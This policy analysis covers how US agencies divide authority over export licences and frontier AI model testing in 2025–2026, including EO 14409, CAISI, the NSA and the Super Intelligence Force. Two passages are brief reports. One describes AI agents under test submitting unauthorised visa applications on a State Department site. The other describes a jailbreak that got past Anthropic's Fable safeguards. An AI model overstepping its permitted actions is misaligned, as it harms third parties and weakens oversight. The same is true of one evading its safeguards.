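The percentages are approximate because a case can begin in one year and end in the next. Departments used the dispute procedure for only about one application in sixty, and about one in fourteen of those disputes went beyond the Operating Committee. BIS denied 580 applications that year, about as many as departments disputed.

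The figures don't show whether departments accept the chair's decisions because they find the arguments convincing, because the stakes are small, or because their assistant secretaries have no time to read the files. They do suggest that one official can settle many disputes if losing departments have a short deadline to appeal and must sign their names to the appeal. The National Security Council, where one department's objection can send an issue to the president, would struggle to handle 614 cases a year.

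The Operating Committee has had trouble too. Its decisions without consensus rose by 60 per cent over the fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to the summary of the House report. Eileen Albanese, a senior BIS official, said that after BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, other agencies needed time to digest the complex new rules, and the resulting disputes overwhelmed a committee "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute." Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024) reported her remarks.

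The 614 cases came before that increase and already averaged about twelve a week. BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* now describes the chair as deciding "on average within 14 days", but the regulation sets 14 days as the maximum.

Albanese's account also suggests that agencies could settle what a rule means once, rather than hold more meetings. This would be quicker, because if four departments read a new chip rule in four ways, they will repeat the same argument over every shipment. It was probably part of BIS's aim when, as she put it, it worked to make sure all the agencies were using the same requirements.

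Staffing for licence reviews has not kept pace with the workload. The number of licence applications BIS processed in a year rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023, but the division that reviews them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. These figures come from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

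GAO also found that some disputes were about access to information. BIS and the other departments use different computer systems for applications, and few reviewers at Defense and Energy can open the classified website that holds BIS's reports on whether foreign buyers are trustworthy. Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute procedure, because BIS then had to share more information. Some of the 614 cases officially counted as disagreements may therefore have been requests for information.

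The officials recognised that using a denial to obtain a file is inefficient, but it is a predictable response to the rules. If a reviewer who lacks information doesn't respond within thirty days, the silence counts as consent, while a denial keeps the case open. GAO recommended that Commerce give reviewers access to all the relevant information, and Commerce agreed.

### Conditions that disappeared

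A department can win a vote and still not get what was agreed, because another agency carries out the decision. Defense officials told GAO that, on seven licences, BIS had removed one or more of the conditions agreed by the Operating Committee without consulting Defense. They discovered this only when they looked up old licences as precedents for new applications.

BIS disputed part of the account. It said it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven licences. It said it had also removed conditions that repeated the exporter's existing promises from three others, and conditions that did not fit the transaction from the last two. BIS relied on a 2014 memorandum about standard licence terms. Defense replied that the leaders of both agencies understood the memorandum not to let BIS act alone.

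The other departments had accepted the seven sales on certain terms, and they could not be sure BIS had kept those terms unless someone checked the final licences. The deletions may have been harmless, and seven licences are few beside the tens of thousands BIS handles each year. BIS said that in 2023 it had agreed to stop removing such conditions and to send them to the dispute procedure instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, because the seven cases had already been through that procedure. Giving each department a copy of the final licence and a few days to object to any change would address the problem more directly.

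### Deadlines without a penalty

In February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, exporters complained that licence applications had stalled. The Semiconductor Industry Association told members that BIS's acting head wanted to check licences against the new administration's policy, and that licensing officers had put some applications on "hold". The association's sources said there was no formal freeze, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025).

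Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* later reported a broader suspension, saying that officers had been told to stop all licence processing and that the halt lasted months and was still in effect in March 2025. Its evidence was one unnamed person and photographs of an officer's written procedures. The photographs are better evidence than an association's second-hand reassurance, but the department declined to comment and nobody has said how many applications were affected.

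The order's time limits deal much better with delays by a reviewing agency than with delays by BIS. If Defense misses its deadline, BIS can proceed without it. But if BIS never refers an application, Defense has no opportunity to make a recommendation or appeal. The order also bars companies from using it to sue the government, so an applicant whose ninety days have passed cannot use it to enforce the limit in court.

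BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The average was 60 days in 2024 and only 38 in fiscal year 2023. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* presents the year's licensing as quick and compares the latest average with the ninety-day limit, which makes it look better. Many cases could have taken much longer than 62 days, and the average excludes applications still waiting for a decision.

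### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The 2025 and 2026 decisions on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China began above these committees. BIS's 2025 report lists restrictions on the H20 among the year's achievements. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the Biden administration had let the company sell it there without a licence. Within months of imposing the restrictions, the Trump administration agreed to allow sales again. The president told reporters that he had bargained with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the government's share of the revenue.

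In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China, again in return for a share of the money. BIS then changed its licensing policy to consider applications for such chips case by case.

The president and a small circle around him therefore settled the main question of whether China should have the chips at all. Under Executive Order 12981, a career official would have made the first recommendation on an objection from Defense or State, and the objection would have reached the president last, with the arguments in writing. Instead, the president announced his decision before the departments had voted on shipments under the new policy. A secretary of defense who lost a later vote could still appeal, but the appeal would go to the president, who had already announced his decision.

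Trump announced his decisions but not the departments' recommendations, and the government keeps individual licence files confidential, so neither source shows the public which agencies objected or how hard they pressed. An agency that disliked the policy might also have chosen to contest the conditions on each sale, which the procedure still allowed.

Trump did not have to break the order to do any of this. The order's dispute process deals with individual licence applications, while presidents and their appointees set the general policy those applications must satisfy, so results can change greatly under the same voting rules. According to BIS's 2025 report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. BIS made the comparison to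 criticise the previous administration, and the first figure covers a whole presidency, but the longer period cannot explain such a large gap.

The written rules remain useful after a president has chosen the policy, because officials must still decide whether a particular Chinese buyer is linked to the army, how many chips it may have, and what happens if it resells them. Four departments with a deadline and a right of appeal are well placed to argue about these questions if BIS sends them the application.

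## Dividing authority over the testing of frontier models in the United States

Executive Order 12981 sets out a step-by-step procedure for settling disagreements among four departments over export licences. In the spring of 2026, the US government had no such procedure for disagreements over testing frontier models, although several agencies wanted a role in the testing.

Testing frontier models involves several jobs: choosing which models to examine, getting access to them, running the tests, deciding whether the results are alarming, telling the developer or the public, and perhaps stopping a release. If a president gives these jobs to different agencies, each can do the part it knows best without waiting for the others to agree. But the agency with the test results may be unable to make anyone act on them, and the agency that can stop a release may not have to look at any results first.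 Agencies may also fight over a job if the president's order leaves unclear which of them is responsible for it.

### CAISI before the order

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Early in Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

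CAISI can test American companies' unreleased models only if the developers agree. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to disclose the testing publicly and did not cover other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026 the administration announced further voluntary agreements, as the accounting firm EY noted in a client summary. These were with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department soon removed the details from its website.

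No law obliges a developer or another agency to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI's funding for 2026 was also small, at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, but CAISI's technical staff was among the best in Washington. That staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

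In November 2024 the institute announced that it would chair a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which brought in agencies with more money and access to secrets. Its members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together and to assess models for risks such as help with nuclear, biological and cyber attacks. The institute, a civilian office, ran the meetings, and the security agencies supplied experts and classified knowledge. The taskforce had no power over developers, so it did not solve the problem of getting anyone to act on test results.

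CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Lutnick called the evaluation "groundbreaking" in NIST's announcement. CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026.

CAISI had more trouble keeping a director. That same month the White House asked Collin Burns to resign four days after he took the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, former Energy Department official Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head. Axios reported that Fall was resigning, while House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) cited public reports that the White House had forced him out too.

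### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called in bank chief executives to discuss the danger. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House, wanted the government to give more weight to security when it evaluated models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, warned that excessive testing could slow the release of new models, whichever agency ran it.

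The administration shelved a first draft of the order after White House officials and companies said it could hurt innovation, according to EY. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a post in the personal newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), reports that the president abandoned a planned signing about two weeks before the final one. The first draft had asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Politico. The order Trump signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. This looks like a compromise in which Bessent and Cairncross got the security agencies into the process in exchange for a shorter wait for the industry's allies, but no public document records who asked for which change.

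The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has two main parts. Section 2, on protecting computer systems, tells the Committee on National Security Systems to improve the defences of secret government networks, the Defense Department those of military networks, and CISA those of civilian ones. CISA must also help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools. Two smaller clauses tell the White House budget office to look for grant money and the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of cyber specialists.

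The same section tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse must keep its members from duplicating searches, confirm that the flaws they find are real, and decide which fixes should go out first. This work is much closer to what CISA ordinarily does, though the Treasury knows the banks well, and CISA has only a right to be consulted. The order provides no money for the clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any in its 2027 budget.

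Section 3 covers testing. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model" for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director; president's science and technology adviser; Commerce, through NIST's director |
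| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same three |
| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National cyber director; science and technology adviser; director of CISA; others from the Defense Department as appropriate |

The order does not name CAISI, which was already testing models for cyber capabilities. Commerce must be consulted on the benchmark and the framework, but neither it nor the Treasury is on the list for the final determination.

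The wording of that determination is slightly unclear. The sentence before it is about setting the threshold at which a model becomes covered, so the NSA's director certainly sets the threshold. He probably also decides whether individual models qualify, because developers can ask the government about a model and no one else is assigned to answer.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The period therefore ends before the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer still. If the developer in the invented case used the full 30 days and then gave banks and hospitals 45 days of early access, the public would get the model

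30 + 45 = 75 days

after the government did. The order has no limit on the second period.

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one by this order anyway, because it cited no statute that would allow it. The clause limits only what officials can read into section 3. It does not remove their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

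The order gave the three lead agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework, but it has no rule for settling disagreements between them. If the NSA wanted a low threshold and the Treasury thought it would cover too many companies, the NSA's director could decide. If they disagreed about how long trusted partners should have a model, only the president or someone acting for him could settle it.

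Three days after the order, Trump's national security memorandum on AI gave security agencies more work with the same companies. He directed the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, but not the secretary of commerce, to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. The article, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The same people said White House officials had ordered the removal of the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

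The public record is thinner, and the government has not released a written instruction. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the entire administration was working closely together, but she did not deny the report. On 30 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, released a letter asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let CAISI publish its research, but the letter too cited reports of the halt. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI was no longer publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate content. He also cited a July evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart, so some of CAISI's findings were still reaching the public.

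Press accounts also differ on how far the instruction went. Semafor reported that officials told CAISI to "cease its efforts" while they implemented the order. The Journal and Transformer reported that CAISI kept testing models internally, which fits better with its part in the Anthropic dispute that began days later.

According to the Journal, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation. Some were angry that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI told officials it was important to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources. Cairncross may also have had a practical reason for the halt, because a public report on a model's hacking skills could reveal what the new classified benchmark measures. No official has publicly given that explanation.

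As head of CAISI's department, Lutnick had formal authority over its publications. The executive order lists Cairncross as someone to consult and does not mention publication. But Cairncross may have had more authority for his instruction than his White House post gave him. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios around April 2026 to manage the centre jointly with him, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If that is right, Lutnick had let Cairncross help run the centre before their aims came into conflict.

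The dispute was over jurisdiction, and nobody argued that CAISI's test findings were wrong. The side closer to the president won, and the public record shows no formal ruling.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch both off.

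It did so with an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips going to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This one applied to every foreign person, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone.

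The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, suggests that the letter stretched both. BIS had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter.

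According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the bureau had issued the letter without an interagency review, and that such letters did not need the agreement of State, Defense and Energy. This is a large gap in the licensing rules. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, those three departments would have had thirty days to comment and a right to appeal. They had neither when Commerce decided that Anthropic needed a licence, which was the more important decision for a product with so many foreign users.

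Most of the account of how Commerce reached its decision comes from unnamed sources. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had been testing Fable and found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

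The two sides describe 12 June differently. Officials said they spent hours asking Anthropic to act and turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

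Lutnick signed the letter, but he may not have made the decision. A US official said he was acting at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos until then, and he told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. In his testimony, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks.

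Officials also had more than one aim. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that would get the earlier Mythos model, and then disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a similar worry. Concern about Chinese access would explain better than the jailbreak why the letter covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen partners. Another official gave a third reason: the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own security systems (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). A better safeguard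 on Fable would address the jailbreak, but not the concerns about Anthropic's partners or the government's own weak networks.

Many people outside government suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. Sacks denied any connection.

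### What the tests showed

The government had test results before it acted. CAISI seems to have tested the model itself days before the shutdown, though to little effect, as Transformer reported. The administration also had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce, but did not say what CAISI had found.

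Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

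If those results are right, they are a strong objection to the stated reason for the controls, though they come from the company with the most to lose. An administration official replied that other models were not a threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. That would be a reason to control the model even if this jailbreak were harmless, but it does not show that the jailbreak gave anyone access to the dangerous abilities.

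Testing became more important once the models were off. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and Fall, Kessler and Cairncross met the company on 15 June. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic hoped to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

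On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely. He cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Several agency heads had approved the changes by then. It also helped that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

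One disagreement about the tests remains. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," but the US official said that CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate. Both could be true, because very strong safeguards can still fall short of what the government wanted. CAISI's report would show what its testers had concluded, but earlier that month officials had told it to stop publishing such reports.

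### A security agency or a civilian tester

The NSA has information that CAISI's staff may lack. It can see which flaws foreign intelligence services already exploit, so it can judge whether a model would give them anything new. It may also know that a company on a partner list has ties to a hostile government. The NSA also has good reason to keep its benchmark secret, because developers could train a model to do well on published questions, and attackers could learn from them which tasks the government thinks AI can now do. A secretary of defense is also likely to take a warning from the NSA more seriously than one from a small office at NIST.

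But like the signals agency in the invented case, the NSA has a conflict of interest, because it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. When the NSA sets the threshold and the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a model crossed the threshold because it was dangerous or because the agency wanted more time to examine it.

A civilian tester can publish its findings, so independent researchers can find its mistakes, and hospitals and foreign allies can see the danger for themselves. Developers also have less to fear from it. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden administration, and analysts told the Journal that companies might change their release plans if they thought security officials would hold their models back. Such fears matter a good deal under a voluntary system, because a developer can show the government as little as it likes.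 But companies may like CAISI partly because it has no power to stop them, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that CAISI would be the better judge.

CAISI's record is also hard to assess. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses or reported its findings to the companies privately.

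The NSA and CAISI could sensibly divide the work, with the NSA running the classified cyber tests and CAISI testing everything else and publishing what it safely can, much as TRAINS brought the two agencies together in 2024. Executive Order 14409 does not prevent this, but it neither gives CAISI a right to publish nor requires anyone to read CAISI's results before restricting a model.

### The unpublished framework

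The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things the public did not know, including which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. CNA reported that the centre, renamed CAISSI that autumn, has a role in the framework, though by then the White House was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

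The government had one trial run before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad release on about 8 July. No public rule determined when the review began or what would happen if the government never answered. Tech Policy Press argued that a legitimate framework would set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model.

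Critics on the left and right say the result amounts to licensing. The liberal Center for American Progress thinks the June shutdown made the voluntary programme compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made much the same argument in June. Administration officials can reply that the order itself requires nothing and that OpenAI agreed to wait. But when a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

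As a result, delay now helps agencies that want more time before a model is released. Under the formal rules, developers can still release a model whenever they like, so such an agency would have to persuade other agencies to act. But since June developers have had good reason to wait for approval, and the agency may need only to withhold its own.

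## One official in charge: czars, coordinators and the Super Intelligence Force

When agencies disagree, governments often put one official in charge of the subject. Americans call this official a czar, although few czars can give orders to anyone outside their own office. President Trump appointed one for AI on 4 October 2026, when he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Seven weeks later Clayton was also running the White House's cyber security office, because the president had removed its director.

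Such an official is more generally called a single principal, meaning one named person who answers to the head of government for settling a matter that several agencies share. The appeal is that one person can decide quickly. In the invented case of the model that finds software flaws, the official could hear all five agencies and choose a release date the same day. Whether the agencies kept to that date would depend on the official's powers.

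### What makes a czar powerful

A coordinator's influence usually depends most on access to the head of government. Department heads return a coordinator's calls if they think the coordinator will see the president later that day. A coordinator with good access also knows roughly what the president would decide, so many disputes can be settled without going to the president. But a president can withdraw access without announcing it, and agencies notice quickly.

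A say over budgets gives a coordinator more regular influence on agencies, because they request money every year. A coordinator with weak budget powers can read and comment on these requests, while one with stronger powers can declare a request inadequate or move money between agencies. The coordinator also needs analysts to check what agencies claim. Without them, a coordinator in the invented case would have to rely on the signals agency's own assessment of how dangerous the model was.

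Very few czars have the right to decide. Congress gives most legal powers to particular officials, such as the secretary of commerce. A coordinator who disagrees with the secretary about an export licence cannot sign it in the secretary's place, and has to persuade the secretary or get the president to intervene.

A post is harder for a president to get rid of if Congress created it. The office then outlasts the president, and its holder normally needs Senate confirmation. A president can create and abolish other posts quickly. Time in post also matters, because an official who dislikes a coordinator's decision may only need to work slowly until the coordinator leaves.

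Six American posts combine these powers in different ways.

| Post | Access to the president | Say over budgets | Staff | Right to decide | Legal standing | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug policy director | Heads an office within the president's own executive office | Certifies whether agencies' drug budgets are adequate | Own office | Writes the national drug strategy; cannot command the agencies | Statute of 1988; Senate confirmation | No fixed term |
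| Director of National Intelligence | Main intelligence adviser, by law | Prepares the national intelligence budget; can move limited sums | Large office | Sets priorities for agencies that mostly belong to other departments | Statute of 2004; Senate confirmation | No fixed term |
| Ebola coordinator, 2014 | Mainly through two senior advisers | None of his own | Relied on White House and agency staff | None in law | President's appointment | About four months |
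| National Cyber Director | Main cyber adviser, by law | Reviews agencies' cyber budgets and advises on them | Own office, smaller since 2025 | Coordinates policy; other agencies run the defences | Statute of 2021; Senate confirmation | No fixed term; the last two directors served about 13 and 15 months |
| David Sacks as AI adviser | Direct and personal | None | Few of his own | None in law | President's appointment | Temporary employee, up to 130 days a year |
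| Jay Clayton as head of the SIF | Reports to the president and the chief of staff | None announced for AI; prepares the intelligence budget in his other job | Can draw on his own agency | Recommends to the president | President's appointment and a charter | 120 days to make recommendations |

### Drugs, spies and Ebola

The drug policy director has an unusual power over other departments' budgets. Each year the agencies that work on drugs send their plans to the director, who certifies whether the money is enough to carry out the national strategy. In 1997 Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, refused to certify the Pentagon's request. After a public argument, the Pentagon agreed to spend more, though less than he wanted. His refusal embarrassed the Pentagon but did not bind it, since the president still decided what to ask Congress for. An AI coordinator with this power could refuse to certify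 a Commerce Department budget that underfunded CAISI.

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001, to make the spy agencies work together. Most of those agencies belong to departments, above all Defense, and the 2004 law protects the authority of the department heads. In 2009 the director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that normally went to the CIA's station chief. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, told his staff to ignore the instruction. The White House sided with Panetta, and Blair left the following year. Blair had a post established by law, a budget and a large staff, but he could not overrule the CIA without the president's support.

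Ron Klain had almost no formal powers when President Obama made him Ebola coordinator in October 2014. A man had just died of the disease in Dallas, and two of his nurses had caught it. Critics pointed out that Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, had no medical training. But he knew how to get decisions from the White House, and every agency knew that the president wanted the problem dealt with.

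Even so, the agencies followed different policies. Later that month the Pentagon decided to quarantine troops for 21 days after they returned from West Africa, while federal health officials recommended only monitoring for most returning civilian health workers. Klain left in February 2015, when the outbreak had slowed. A temporary coordinator suits an emergency that is likely to end, but companies will probably keep releasing frontier models, and officials who don't like a temporary AI coordinator can wait for the next one.

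### David Sacks, adviser and advocate

David Sacks became Trump's AI adviser at the start of the president's second term, with the formal title "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto" (The White House, 2025). He did not need Senate confirmation. He served as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep working outside government. The White House gave him ethics waivers because he had investments in the technologies he advised on.

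Sacks had no department and no authority over any, but the president listened to him and he took part in writing policy early. He was one of the three officials who signed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Trump also made the holder of Sacks's post co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Michael Kratsios, the science adviser.

Sacks took a side in the argument over testing in the spring of 2026, although the word "czar" suggests somebody who brings the others together. This was not improper, because presidents are entitled to advisers with strong views, but Treasury officials who wanted more testing could hardly ask him to settle the dispute.

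### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the SIF on social media. Clayton chairs it, with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, then Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

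In the invented case's terms, the four leaders represent the intelligence and defence agencies and the consumer regulator. None comes from the commerce ministry, the finance ministry or the civilian cyber defence agency. The selection is odd because, in the real government, the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews of new models and the Treasury had a leading role in designing them. Kupor's agency has little to do with AI, but he spent much of his career in Silicon Valley.

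The task force took up its first case before it had held an official meeting. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk summarised. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this response as the task force's first "action". The SIF did not yet have a charter, so its leaders relied on their other offices and on the president's support.

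They also warned all AI companies by letter that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents or a failure to put things right. No statute allows the SIF to fine anybody, but a company would still be unwise to ignore the letter. Ferguson's commission can take a company to court for deceiving customers, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could force a model offline.

The SIF held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a period of 120 days for answering the main questions about how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counting the days left in October and then the following months gives

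16 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 12 = 120,

so its recommendations to the president are due on 12 February 2027. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, which cited a Bloomberg report of a White House account.

At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The report will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". A shared analysis could settle some facts before the agencies argue about policy, as Kissinger's Verification Panel did. But the panel's working group consisted of government specialists, while the science council's two chairs are political appointees who had already taken sides or helped write the policy. Trump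 also appointed the heads of companies that sell AI or the chips for it to the council, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They know the technology well, but officials who want stricter rules will have an easy reason to discount a reassuring report.

The leaders divided the rest of the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had signed in September. Michael took on a reporting system through which AI developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor planned to ask the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries what they wanted.

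Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Requiring them would probably take a new law, unless an agency could show that an existing law already allowed it.

The clearest results so far concern the accord. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the same date, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

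These arrangements resemble the way the United States regulates companies' accounts, which Clayton knows well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Kupor and other officials think that audits and reports to boards would have serious consequences under securities law, since a listed company can get into trouble for misleading its investors. That would give a voluntary promise some force, though less if the company has promised its investors very little. Auditors have also had much less time to agree on what makes a model safe than accountants have had to agree on what makes a set of books sound.

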